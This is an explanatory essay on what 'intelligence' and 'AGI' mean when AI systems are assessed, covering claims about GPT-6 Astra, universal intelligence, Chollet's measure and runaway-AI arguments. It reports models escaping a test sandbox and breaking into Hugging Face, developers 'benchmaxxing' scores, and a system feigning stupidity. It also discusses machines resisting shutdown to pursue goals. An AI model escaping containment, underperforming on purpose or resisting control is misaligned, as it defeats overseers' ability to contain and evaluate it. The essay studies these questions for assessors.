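# What "intelligence" should mean when AI systems are assessed for safety and social impact

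## What assessors use the word intelligence to do

Intelligence is a general name for mental abilities such as learning, reasoning, solving problems and adapting to new surroundings. Nobody can observe it directly, so psychologists infer it from how people do on tests, and researchers who assess artificial intelligence (AI) systems infer it from how the systems do on sets of tasks. Neither group has settled which abilities the word covers, or how much of them a person or machine must have to count as intelligent. Two related terms are unclear for the same reason. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which tasks, which humans and what level of performance. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Companies, governments and investors rely on these terms when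 they decide whether a system is safe to release or how it will affect employment.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said "I think we're there", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), but left readers to decide for themselves. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X without qualification that "AGI has arrived".

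Neither man named a test that would settle the matter. Accounts differ on whether Brockman had a definition in mind. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he used one of OpenAI's own definitions, systems "generally smarter than humans", and that Huang used none. But OpenAI's charter contains a different definition, which Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet one definition without meeting the other. Brockman did not claim much precision. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would agree on. He now thought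 most people's threshold would fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one.

*Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reported a similar declaration by Huang in March, and TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* adds that he had since described the term as effectively meaningless. Huang also has a financial stake in the claim. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web. This stake explains some of his enthusiasm but doesn't show that the claim is false. Nobody could determine from what Huang wrote whether it is true.

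The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on the subject, found in its report *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. The society therefore compared Astra's published results with the many tests that researchers have proposed. These include the "coffee test", in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. For some tests the society had only results from earlier GPT models, and on other proposed dimensions nobody had directly evaluated Astra. It also warned against crediting Astra with a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, because a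 more capable internal OpenAI model had produced the proof and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it.

The society concluded that the published evidence does not yet support the claim, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. The consultancy Forrester disagreed in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It judged Astra by learning, collaboration and tool-building, and called it an early form of competent AGI, while conceding that its learning lasts for a single session and that it collaborates unreliably. The society and Forrester disagree more about the criteria for AGI than about what Astra did.

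In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, an article for Scientific American, Musser explains how the criteria for AGI diverged. By some older definitions AI reached AGI several years ago, and by others it still lacks essential faculties. The early researchers who adopted the term expected machines to pass the human level eventually, but they attached no special importance to that level. Ben Goertzel, one of them, calls it "an arbitrary point". Since then many people have conflated generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, with how well it handles them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (systems that learn by predicting the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general, so he holds that AGI already exists. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees,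 but he is using a different measure, how much material a system needs in order to learn. Today's models have to read most of the internet to learn what they know.

### Basic concepts of measurement

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejected the Astra claim on more general grounds. She told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that no definition or "measurement construct" is stable enough to judge the claim against. The term "measurement construct" comes from the theory of testing, and physical fitness is an easy example of one.

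Intelligence, like fitness and anxiety, is a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly and that people infer from test results. Suppose a sports club measures its members' fitness by timing them over five kilometres. If the club then declares that "fit" simply means "fast over five kilometres", it has adopted an operational definition, which defines a term by the procedure for measuring it. A member who can run the distance in under 25 minutes, on flat ground in mild weather, on nine attempts out of ten, has shown a capability. A statement of that capability includes the conditions and the success rate. "She is fit" leaves them out, which makes it a more interesting claim and a harder one to check.

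The running time may still be a poor guide to fitness, because a strong swimmer with a bad knee will do badly on it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures, and the swimmer's result is evidence against the construct validity of the club's test. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts some other outcome of interest, such as whether a fire service recruit can carry a hose up eight flights of stairs. A test can have one without much of the other. Times over five kilometres will forecast times over ten kilometres very well, and would still do so even if every doctor decided that running had little to do with fitness.

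In AI, the measured course and the stopwatch correspond to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The runner's shoes, pacemaker and water bottle correspond to the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. The harness can change a result a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, the same Astra model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. OpenAI also altered several of Astra's published figures after the launch; the rate at which the model makes things up went from 4.2% to 2.0% and back again. According to the Live Science article *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspect that such changes come from "benchmaxxing", where a developer reruns a test with slightly different prompts, software or computing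 power in search of the highest score. If a club member ran the course fifty times in different shoes and reported only her best time, that time would be accurate but a poor guide to her next run.

Even an honestly obtained score does not establish construct validity, meaning that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 covers one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems, and that the word "general" probably rules out any single test. The foundation that runs the benchmark does not claim that Astra is AGI. Johnson objects that "generally smarter than humans" omits everything a tester would need to know: which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools and memory. In the runner example, specifying conditions like these turned fitness into a capability.

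### Definitions by test

Operational definitions have long appealed to people in this field as a way to end arguments. In a 1950 paper, the British mathematician Alan Turing set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too vague to discuss and proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Brockman told Stratechery that Turing had provided an "operational definition" under which a machine that passes is intelligent. This common reading slightly overstates Turing's claim, since he was replacing a question that people could not answer with one that they could. Brockman's interviewer remarked that AI has long been able to talk like a human. People still argue about machine intelligence, so many of them must want to know something that the game does not measure.

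In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a starting point for research, to be used until further observation allowed a better definition. If it is taken as final, nobody can ask which test of intelligence is better. Similarly, if fitness is whatever the five-kilometre run measures, then a rowing machine measures something else and can't be a better or worse test of fitness. Every test would have construct validity by definition, so having it would tell us nothing about the test. There would also be as many intelligences as there are tests, unless the scores rose and fell together, a pattern that psychologists attribute to a general factor.

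By 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected about seventy definitions of intelligence from psychologists, AI researchers, dictionaries and other sources, in search of common ground. Many of the definitions overlap, and themes such as learning, adaptation and the pursuit of goals recur, but they would still lead a tester to build quite different tests. A definition that stresses learning requires tasks the system has never met, while one that stresses knowledge requires something closer to an exam.

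### Three jobs for one word

Some of this variety is harmless, because people want different things from the word. A fire brigade might use running times to predict how a recruit will manage on the stairs, a cardiologist to look for signs of a failing heart, and a health ministry to estimate how many hospital beds the country will need. Few people would expect one number to serve all three equally well, but that expectation is common for "intelligence" and "AGI". The September claims use the word for much the same three purposes: predicting performance on untested tasks, warning of danger and forecasting social change.

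Prediction is the most modest of these uses. A firm that is considering giving its paperwork to Astra, but has not tested the model on its own invoices, wants to infer from published scores how well it would do. Astra has a near-perfect score on unfamiliar puzzles, but OpenAI reports only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows with many steps. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since one test may be harder, so it is better to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra improved on Sol on most of OpenAI's own measures, but Live Science reports that it fell well behind Sol in the rankings on GDPval-AA, an independent test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Calling Astra "more intelligent" than Sol would therefore have misled the firm. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, David Rein of METR,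 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said of the models of early 2025 that benchmark results help in comparing models with one another but reveal little about what they can do in the real world. To be useful for prediction, a term must predict performance on tasks outside the test, with some indication of where it stops doing so. The firm would need a breakdown of the questions a model got wrong, but José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, complains in the same article that many developers publish only a single accuracy figure per benchmark.

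A term used to warn, by contrast, has to name the harm and apply early enough for someone to act. It should also allow some false alarms rather than miss a real danger. Before the launch, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios explains that such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and reserved the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. The designation is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards, and OpenAI could apply it without deciding whether Astra was AGI.

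Ability is only part of the danger, however. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped from a sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep them off other systems, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. To foresee that, an assessor would have needed to know the models' propensity (what they tend to do when they have the choice) as well as their skill. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. As The Next Web summarises it, no laboratory has solved monitoring and alignment (getting a system to do what people intend) well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. His warning does not depend on whether Astra is called AGI.

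Forecasting social change is the most ambitious use of the word "intelligence", and the one for which the word is least useful. Investors did not react to Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. This is weak evidence that the arrival of AGI is not a turning point for the economy, since investors may have disbelieved him or already priced in the news. Costs are more informative. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and $50 per million output tokens for Astra, against $4 and $20 for Sol. On general intelligence evaluations, Astra costs about 75% more per task, which directly affects how many firms will use it. Chatbots upset the grading of schoolwork years ago, without any agreement that AGI had arrived. Even if its arrival were confirmed, much would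 remain unsettled. METR, for example, treats the effect of AGI on employment and wages as contested.

A term for this job would have to refer to what AI does at a price and reliability that organisations accept. The definition in OpenAI's charter comes closer by mentioning "economically valuable work", but Johnson objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. An unchanged model could then start to meet the definition because wages had changed.

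For each conception of intelligence, we need to know what its tests measure, which may differ from what their names suggest, and how much the scores depend on the harness. We also need to know whether systems rank in much the same order on puzzles, examinations and office work. If they do, one word may be enough for all of these abilities, but Astra's results on GDPval-AA are an early reason for doubt. Finally, we need to know which measure helps with which of the assessors' tasks. A test that accurately predicts how well a model does office work could still miss the skill that lets it break into a hospital's computers, and an economist could not work out from a measure of either ability how many employers will pay for the model.

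## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

After comparing the definitions they had collected, Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition applies to anything that acts, whether or not it is conscious or resembles a person. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turns the definition into a formula that gives any agent, from a fly to a chess computer, a single number. Nobody can calculate that number for a real system, but the formula is still useful because it shows which choices a tester has to make before calling one system more intelligent than another. The best-known arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous use "intelligence" in a closely related sense.

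### The formula term by term

In this setting, an agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If they are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change its guess. Like treats in animal training, rewards give the agent a goal without requiring it to understand instructions.

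The first term of the formula, V, is the total reward an agent can expect to collect in a given environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1. Within that limit, they wanted the set to be as wide as possible, so they included every environment that a computer program could simulate, even those that involve chance. The set includes chess, the coin game and, as far as anyone knows, the physical universe.

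Because the set of environments is infinite, Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally, so they gave simpler environments more weight. This follows Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests for people also reward this preference. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

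Their yardstick for simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print a zero and repeat. The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. An environment of complexity K gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus K, so each extra bit halves the weight. The score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence and write as the Greek letter upsilon, is then:

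Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. A tester with unlimited powers would put the agent in every environment in the set, multiply its expected reward in each by that environment's weight, and add up the results. A complex environment is not necessarily difficult, since it may give full reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter checked that the formula puts simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also scores low because it excels in one environment of small weight and fails almost everywhere else. A program that only keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation would score higher. Its score rises if it also stores earlier turns, and rises again if it looks two steps ahead instead of one. The highest score goes to AIXI,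 a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment it might be in and every possible future, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

Legg and Hutter did not know where people belong on this scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, so they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. They also ignored how much computing an agent uses, reasoning that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. François Chollet's later alternative, which scores how efficiently a system learns new skills, gives more weight to resources.

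### How the weights decide the ranking

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose only three environments exist, each far less complex than a real one would be, and two agents earn the following rewards.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Maze | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
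| Trading game | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.1/32, or 0.253. Agent B scores 0.3/4 + 0.9/8 + 0.9/32, or 0.216. A therefore counts as more intelligent, even though B does better in two of the three environments and has an average reward of 0.7 against A's 0.4. A leads because the coin game counts twice as much as the maze and eight times as much as the trading game.

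The length of a program depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for tossing coins shortens the program for the coin game, and one with a command for walls and corridors shortens the program for the maze. In the theory, the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, takes the place of the language. On another reference machine, the maze might take 2 bits and the coin game 3. B would then lead by 0.291 to 0.166, although neither agent has changed.

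Legg and Hutter knew about this problem and expected it to be minor for capable agents and simple machines. They could cite a theorem that changing the machine alters the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. But the formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a ten-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. The reversal in the example took a change of one bit.

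Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how extreme such reversals can be. AIXI is the best possible agent on its own reference machine. Another machine can be chosen that gives 99.9% of the total weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. A related construction can favour any computable agent. It gives nearly all the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives zero reward for ever after any departure from it. On such a machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

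Leike and Hutter also showed that we cannot avoid the weights by ranking one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. For any agent, however foolish, and any rival that acts differently, some computable environment rewards exactly what the agent does and punishes the rival. No agent can therefore outrank another under this rule.

These results prove that bad reference machines exist, but they do not show that a tester would choose one. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural. Requiring that a machine have a short translator to some standard machine does not help, because someone still has to choose the standard. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution.

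In practice, choosing a reference machine means deciding which environments matter. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains that a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would favour agents that are good with lists. A machine that closely imitated the physical world would weight each challenge by how likely an agent is to meet it there. This is a reasonable aim, but it replaces the preference for simplicity with a judgement about the world. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Adding up the rewards also assumes that success in a maze and success at trading are amounts of the same thing. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications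 on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) therefore treats the formula as an example of realism, the view that intelligence is one real capacity on which different systems can be ranked.

### From the formula to a test

Even after choosing a reference machine, nobody can compute the sum, because it has infinitely many terms and its weights can't be computed either. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a tester would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs never finish, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. Even a simplified, computable measure of complexity can require a lot of computation. Legg and Veness mention an earlier intelligence test whose designers had to run more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

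Legg and Hutter did not think this disqualified the definition, which they compared with the definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern, but nobody can verify that, so statisticians check it for a long list of patterns instead. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, a sequence with a pattern missing from the list would count as random. Legg and Hutter thought it better to define the ideal and then improve the tests. Unlike Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests test, this approach lets researchers ask whether a practical test has construct validity.

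Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) made the first serious attempt at such a test in *Measuring universal intelligence*. They wanted it to work for a person, an ape or a program, however slow or fast. They called it an "anytime test" because an examiner should be able to stop it at any moment and still have a usable score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe made several changes to the theory to achieve this. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure, and their test uses a finite sample of environments instead of all of them. Every environment in the sample has to respond immediately and distinguish good agents from bad ones. It also has to be balanced, so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero. This excludes Legg and Hutter's environments that give full reward for doing nothing. The test adapts its difficulty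 to the agent, as some computerised school examinations do. Agents that do well move on to more complex environments and agents that struggle get simpler ones, so that the examiner does not waste time on tasks that are far too easy or too hard. They also gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had, which would have helped agent B in the small example above.

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. They noticed that if a computer writes programs by choosing bits at random, each extra bit of length makes a given program half as likely to appear. Random sampling therefore gives programs roughly the right weights, and a tester only has to run the agent in each one and average the rewards. Legg and Veness wrote their environments in a tiny language with eight basic symbols and discarded programs that ran too long. They usually tested each agent on 10,000 samples.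 In runs of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the expected order, from random action at zero up to an approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs, the AIXI approximation no longer came first, because its more elaborate model of the world took longer to learn. Small changes to the language made little difference. This is mild evidence that the reference machine matters less in practice than the proofs suggest, but all the variants belonged to one family, and Legg and Veness accept that others would have to try different machines.

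Results from the anytime test were harder to interpret. According to its web page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the anYnt project that developed the test ran from 2009 to 2011 and compared people with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns which actions bring reward. Legg and Veness report that the people did no better than the algorithm. They suspect that the environments' random structure suited algorithms better than human minds. If so, the test missed much of what people mean by intelligence. A measure that ranks people level with a simple algorithm would be a strange basis for claims about human-level AI, though someone committed to the definition could reply that people are less generally intelligent than they suppose, as Legg and Hutter had already wondered.

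### What safety arguments take from this conception

The oldest argument about runaway machine intelligence predates the formula by four decades. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

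Good's argument reaches an intelligence explosion so quickly because his definition already includes skill at machine design. Legg and Hutter's definition does not guarantee that skill, because designing an AI system is a complex environment with a tiny weight, and an agent could fail at it completely without noticeably lowering its score. Anyone who argues for an explosion from a high average over many environments therefore needs separate evidence that the system is good at AI research.

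The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the other half of the argument, which concerns the goals such a machine might have. In a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, or working out how to reach a goal. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of this skill can go with almost any final goal. A machine could be extremely good at planning and have no goal except to calculate more digits of pi. Bostrom adds that agents with very different final goals would have some of the same reasons to act. The machine calculating pi, for example, could calculate more digits if it had more computers and was not switched off. A very capable machine with a harmless-sounding goal might therefore compete with people for resources and resist their control.

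The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. It would still be true if a particular way of training AI systems reliably produced decent goals. It rules out only the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be good.

Legg and Hutter's framework makes the thesis easy to accept because the environment assigns the rewards, and the same learning agent will pursue whatever earns them. But their score differs slightly from what Bostrom means by intelligence. Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that predicts and plans equally well but tries to collect as little reward as possible. Bostrom's definition makes the two agents equally intelligent, with different goals, while Legg and Hutter's formula rates AIXI as extremely intelligent and gives its twin the lowest score of any agent.

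This is a practical problem for anyone who tests AI systems. A low score can mean that the system lacks the skill or that it is not pursuing the reward the tester set, and the tester cannot tell which from the score alone. anYnt's page ends, half in jest, with a passage from the science fiction writer Stanisław Lem about the "mimicretin", a computer that plays stupid so that people will leave it in peace. A measure of capability is only as good as the tester's grounds for thinking that the system tried, and whether it tried is a question about propensity.

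### Whether the arguments change the meaning of the word

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for danger from AI uses "intelligence" in two different senses. As they present it, the first premise is that AI may become superintelligent and that people would then lose control of it. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think the first premise needs general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, which includes the ability to reflect on what is worth doing. They find the second plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching goals already in place. If the word means something different in each premise, the conclusion does not follow. If it means general intelligence in both, a machine able to think about anything could also think about its goals, and might drop a foolish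 one. If it means instrumental intelligence in both, Müller and Cannon doubt that such skill would take a machine beyond human control.

A defender of Bostrom's thesis can answer by using "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. Designing a better AI system, finding weaknesses in a computer network and persuading an official all involve working towards a given end, and none obviously requires the agent to ask whether that end is worthwhile. An agent that can ask this question still may not act on the answer, just as a person can understand every argument against smoking and go on smoking. Bostrom anticipated some of this by stating his thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality or reason, words that some philosophers take to include caring about the right things.

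This reply makes the argument valid, but only by assuming that instrumental skill can reach a very high level without the kind of reflection Müller and Cannon have in mind. That assumption is about how minds and machines work, so no definition can settle whether it is true. Müller and Cannon also accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage, though they don't think it would do so through superintelligence.

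The economist Robin Hanson argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*. He imagined someone who discovers a grand theory of betterness and uses it to make himself better, including better at improving the theory, until he is soon making everything in the world much better. Nobody worries about this, because "better" summarizes success at many unrelated things, such as cooking, accountancy and telling jokes, and doesn't name one thing that a person could discover how to increase. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" works the same way for mental tasks. He expects machines to overtake people at most of these tasks eventually, but through many separate improvements made in many places, without one system suddenly getting far ahead of the rest.

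Universal intelligence is open to this objection because it is a weighted average of success at different things, and an average can rise without any single cause. In the small example, a programmer could raise agent A's score by teaching it to solve mazes without making it any better at programming agents.

The philosopher David Chalmers had answered this kind of worry in 2010. He first stated the explosion argument in terms of intelligence, then showed that it works without the word. Suppose that increasing some capacity, G, brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. Chalmers calls such a capacity self-amplifying. Suppose also that G is correlated with another capacity that people care about, H, such as scientific or strategic ability. If systems with more G build successors, and nothing intervenes, G will explode and H will increase with it. G need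 not be general, and people need not agree to call it intelligence. It could be as narrow as skill at designing learning algorithms.

Much depends on the word "proportionate". If each generation designs a successor with 10% more G, the twenty-fifth successor has about eleven times as much as the original. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, G never rises much more than 21% above its starting level. Chalmers accepted that returns might diminish in this way, that G might not correlate with anything important, and that people or circumstances might prevent the systems from using their abilities.

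His restatement answers the charge that the argument works only because "intelligence" is vague. It does not show that a self-amplifying capacity exists, and Hanson's view that progress comes from many small improvements gives reason to doubt that one system would contain it. But the dispute is now about things that someone could measure, such as how much a given improvement in AI speeds up the next one. An assessor who wants early warning of an explosion should look for that feedback, which a score averaged over unrelated environments would hide.

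Intelligence also differs from power. Legg and Hutter illustrate part of the difference with a game. A stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says "yes" gets the note, and one who says "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player says "yes" without hesitation, and the stranger pulls out a gun and shoots them for it. A less intelligent player who has not understood the rules may say "no" and live. The intelligent player made the choice most likely to succeed on the evidence, but it failed because of a fact that nobody could have inferred.

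Intelligence in this sense means choosing well across many environments. Power, the ability to bring things about in the actual world, depends on good choices but also on money, legal authority, physical machinery, allies and luck. In a 2022 list of objections to the case for AI catastrophe, the researcher Katja Grace argued that people dominate other animals largely because they cooperate and inherit knowledge, so a machine cleverer than any one person would not automatically have more power than humanity.

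Bostrom's side can answer that skill at planning includes skill at acquiring power. A capable system without money could earn some, and one without hands could persuade or pay people to act for it. The strength of this answer depends on which routes are open to the system. A system that can send messages, run code and hold an account has many more routes than one that only answers a supervised user's questions, even if both use the same underlying model. Safety assessors therefore need to know what a system can reach as well as how well it plans, and only planning skill resembles anything in Legg and Hutter's formula.

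### GPT-6 Astra under this definition

Nobody can compute Astra's universal intelligence, but the definition shows what a claim about it would have to specify. Under this definition, OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" would mean that Astra scores higher than a human on a stated reference machine. The comparison makes sense in principle, because Legg and Hutter allow the agent to be a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. But neither score is available, and neither Brockman nor Huang said which environments should count or how much weight each should get. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) uses different mathematics to reach a similar conclusion, that a claim of AGI such as "AGI has arrived" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, the measure of success and the resources available.

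Anyone making such a claim would also have to say which agent is being tested. The formula scores whatever chooses the actions, and for Astra that includes the harness. So Astra with one of the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses and Astra with the other would count as two agents with different scores.

A laboratory could try to estimate Astra's score by sampling random environments as Legg and Veness did. Their standard test, with 10,000 environments of 100,000 turns each, requires a billion decisions. At even a hundred input tokens per decision, the input alone would cost about $1 million at Astra's listed price. A firm that wants to automate its invoices would learn little from the result, because it would describe Astra's performance in tiny random programs, many of which looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness once the programs reached about thirty symbols.

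The published results do support the weaker judgement that Astra would almost certainly score higher than Deep Blue with any reference machine a tester chose in good faith, because it handles a far wider range of tasks. Astra is harder to compare with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because neither model wins on every test. They are in much the same position as agents A and B, and which of them is more intelligent depends on how much weight office work gets.

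A score also would not have helped OpenAI decide whether Astra was too dangerous to release in full. Breaking into a well-defended computer system is a complex environment, so its weight in the sum is close to zero. A program that only found flaws in software would score about as badly as Deep Blue, even though the software's owners would have good reason to fear it.

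## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Legg and Hutter's formula gives Deep Blue a low score because chess is only one environment. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that success at many more games would not by itself show intelligence. Developers can give a machine as much skill as they like, either by building in knowledge of the task or by allowing unlimited practice. He therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns knowledge and practice into new skills. This idea led to the ARC-AGI tests, and Astra's most widely quoted score comes from the third of them.

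### How developers buy skill

People have to learn chess, and those who can learn it can usually learn many other things, so playing well is reasonable evidence of a person's intelligence. A programmer can give a computer the same skill by writing in the rules and a fast way of searching through moves, but the resulting program may be unable to learn draughts. In that case, Chollet attributes the intelligence to the programmer.

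Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system, which does the learning, from a skill program, which is what it produces. When a laboratory trains a neural network to play one game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is only a skill program. AI researchers have long complained that whenever a machine masters a task, critics decide that the task never required intelligence. Chollet thinks this complaint confuses the process of acquiring a skill with its product.

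Chollet offered his definition as a target for research, not as the one true definition. He tied it to tasks that matter to people because he saw no way to assess intelligence on Legg and Hutter's universal scale. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue that discusses his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. An elderly judge who is slow to learn new software may still reason about a case better than anyone else in court.

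### The formula

Chollet's formula multiplies the skill a system reaches by the difficulty of generalising to new situations, then divides by the system's priors (what it knew at the start) plus its experience (what practice offered it). In full, the intelligence of a system over a chosen range of tasks is:

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, one possible sequence of practice situations and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that learns the task only some of the time loses part of its score.

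The other terms use Kolmogorov complexity, the measure of simplicity in Legg and Hutter's formula. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, and H(S) its length in bits. H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it has x to work from, or roughly how much of the solution x leaves out. M₀ is the system before practice, Mₜ is the system at step t, and Dₜ is the data it receives at that step. R is the shortest program that does perfectly in the practice situations. Then:

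- Generalisation difficulty: GD = H(S | R, M₀) / H(S)
- Priors: P = [H(S) − H(S | M₀)] / H(S)
- Experience: E = Σ [H(S | Mₜ) − H(S | Mₜ, Dₜ)] / H(S), summed over the steps of practice

Generalisation difficulty is zero if the simplest behaviour that worked during practice also works in the test, because the system then has nothing new to handle. Priors and experience include only information relevant to the task, so having memorised a botany textbook barely lowers a system's score for learning chess.

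Suppose the shortest program that plays a new board game well is 100 bits long, far shorter than a real one would be. Two learners each start with 20 bits of relevant knowledge, and ten practice positions contain the other 80. The fast learner absorbs everything the first time. The slow learner has to see the same ten positions ten times over. Chollet counts information again whenever a system failed to absorb it before, so suppose the slow learner's experience comes to 180 bits. A third program plays equally well because its developer built in the whole solution. If generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both learners, and the skill, its value and the probability of learning are all 1, the scores are:

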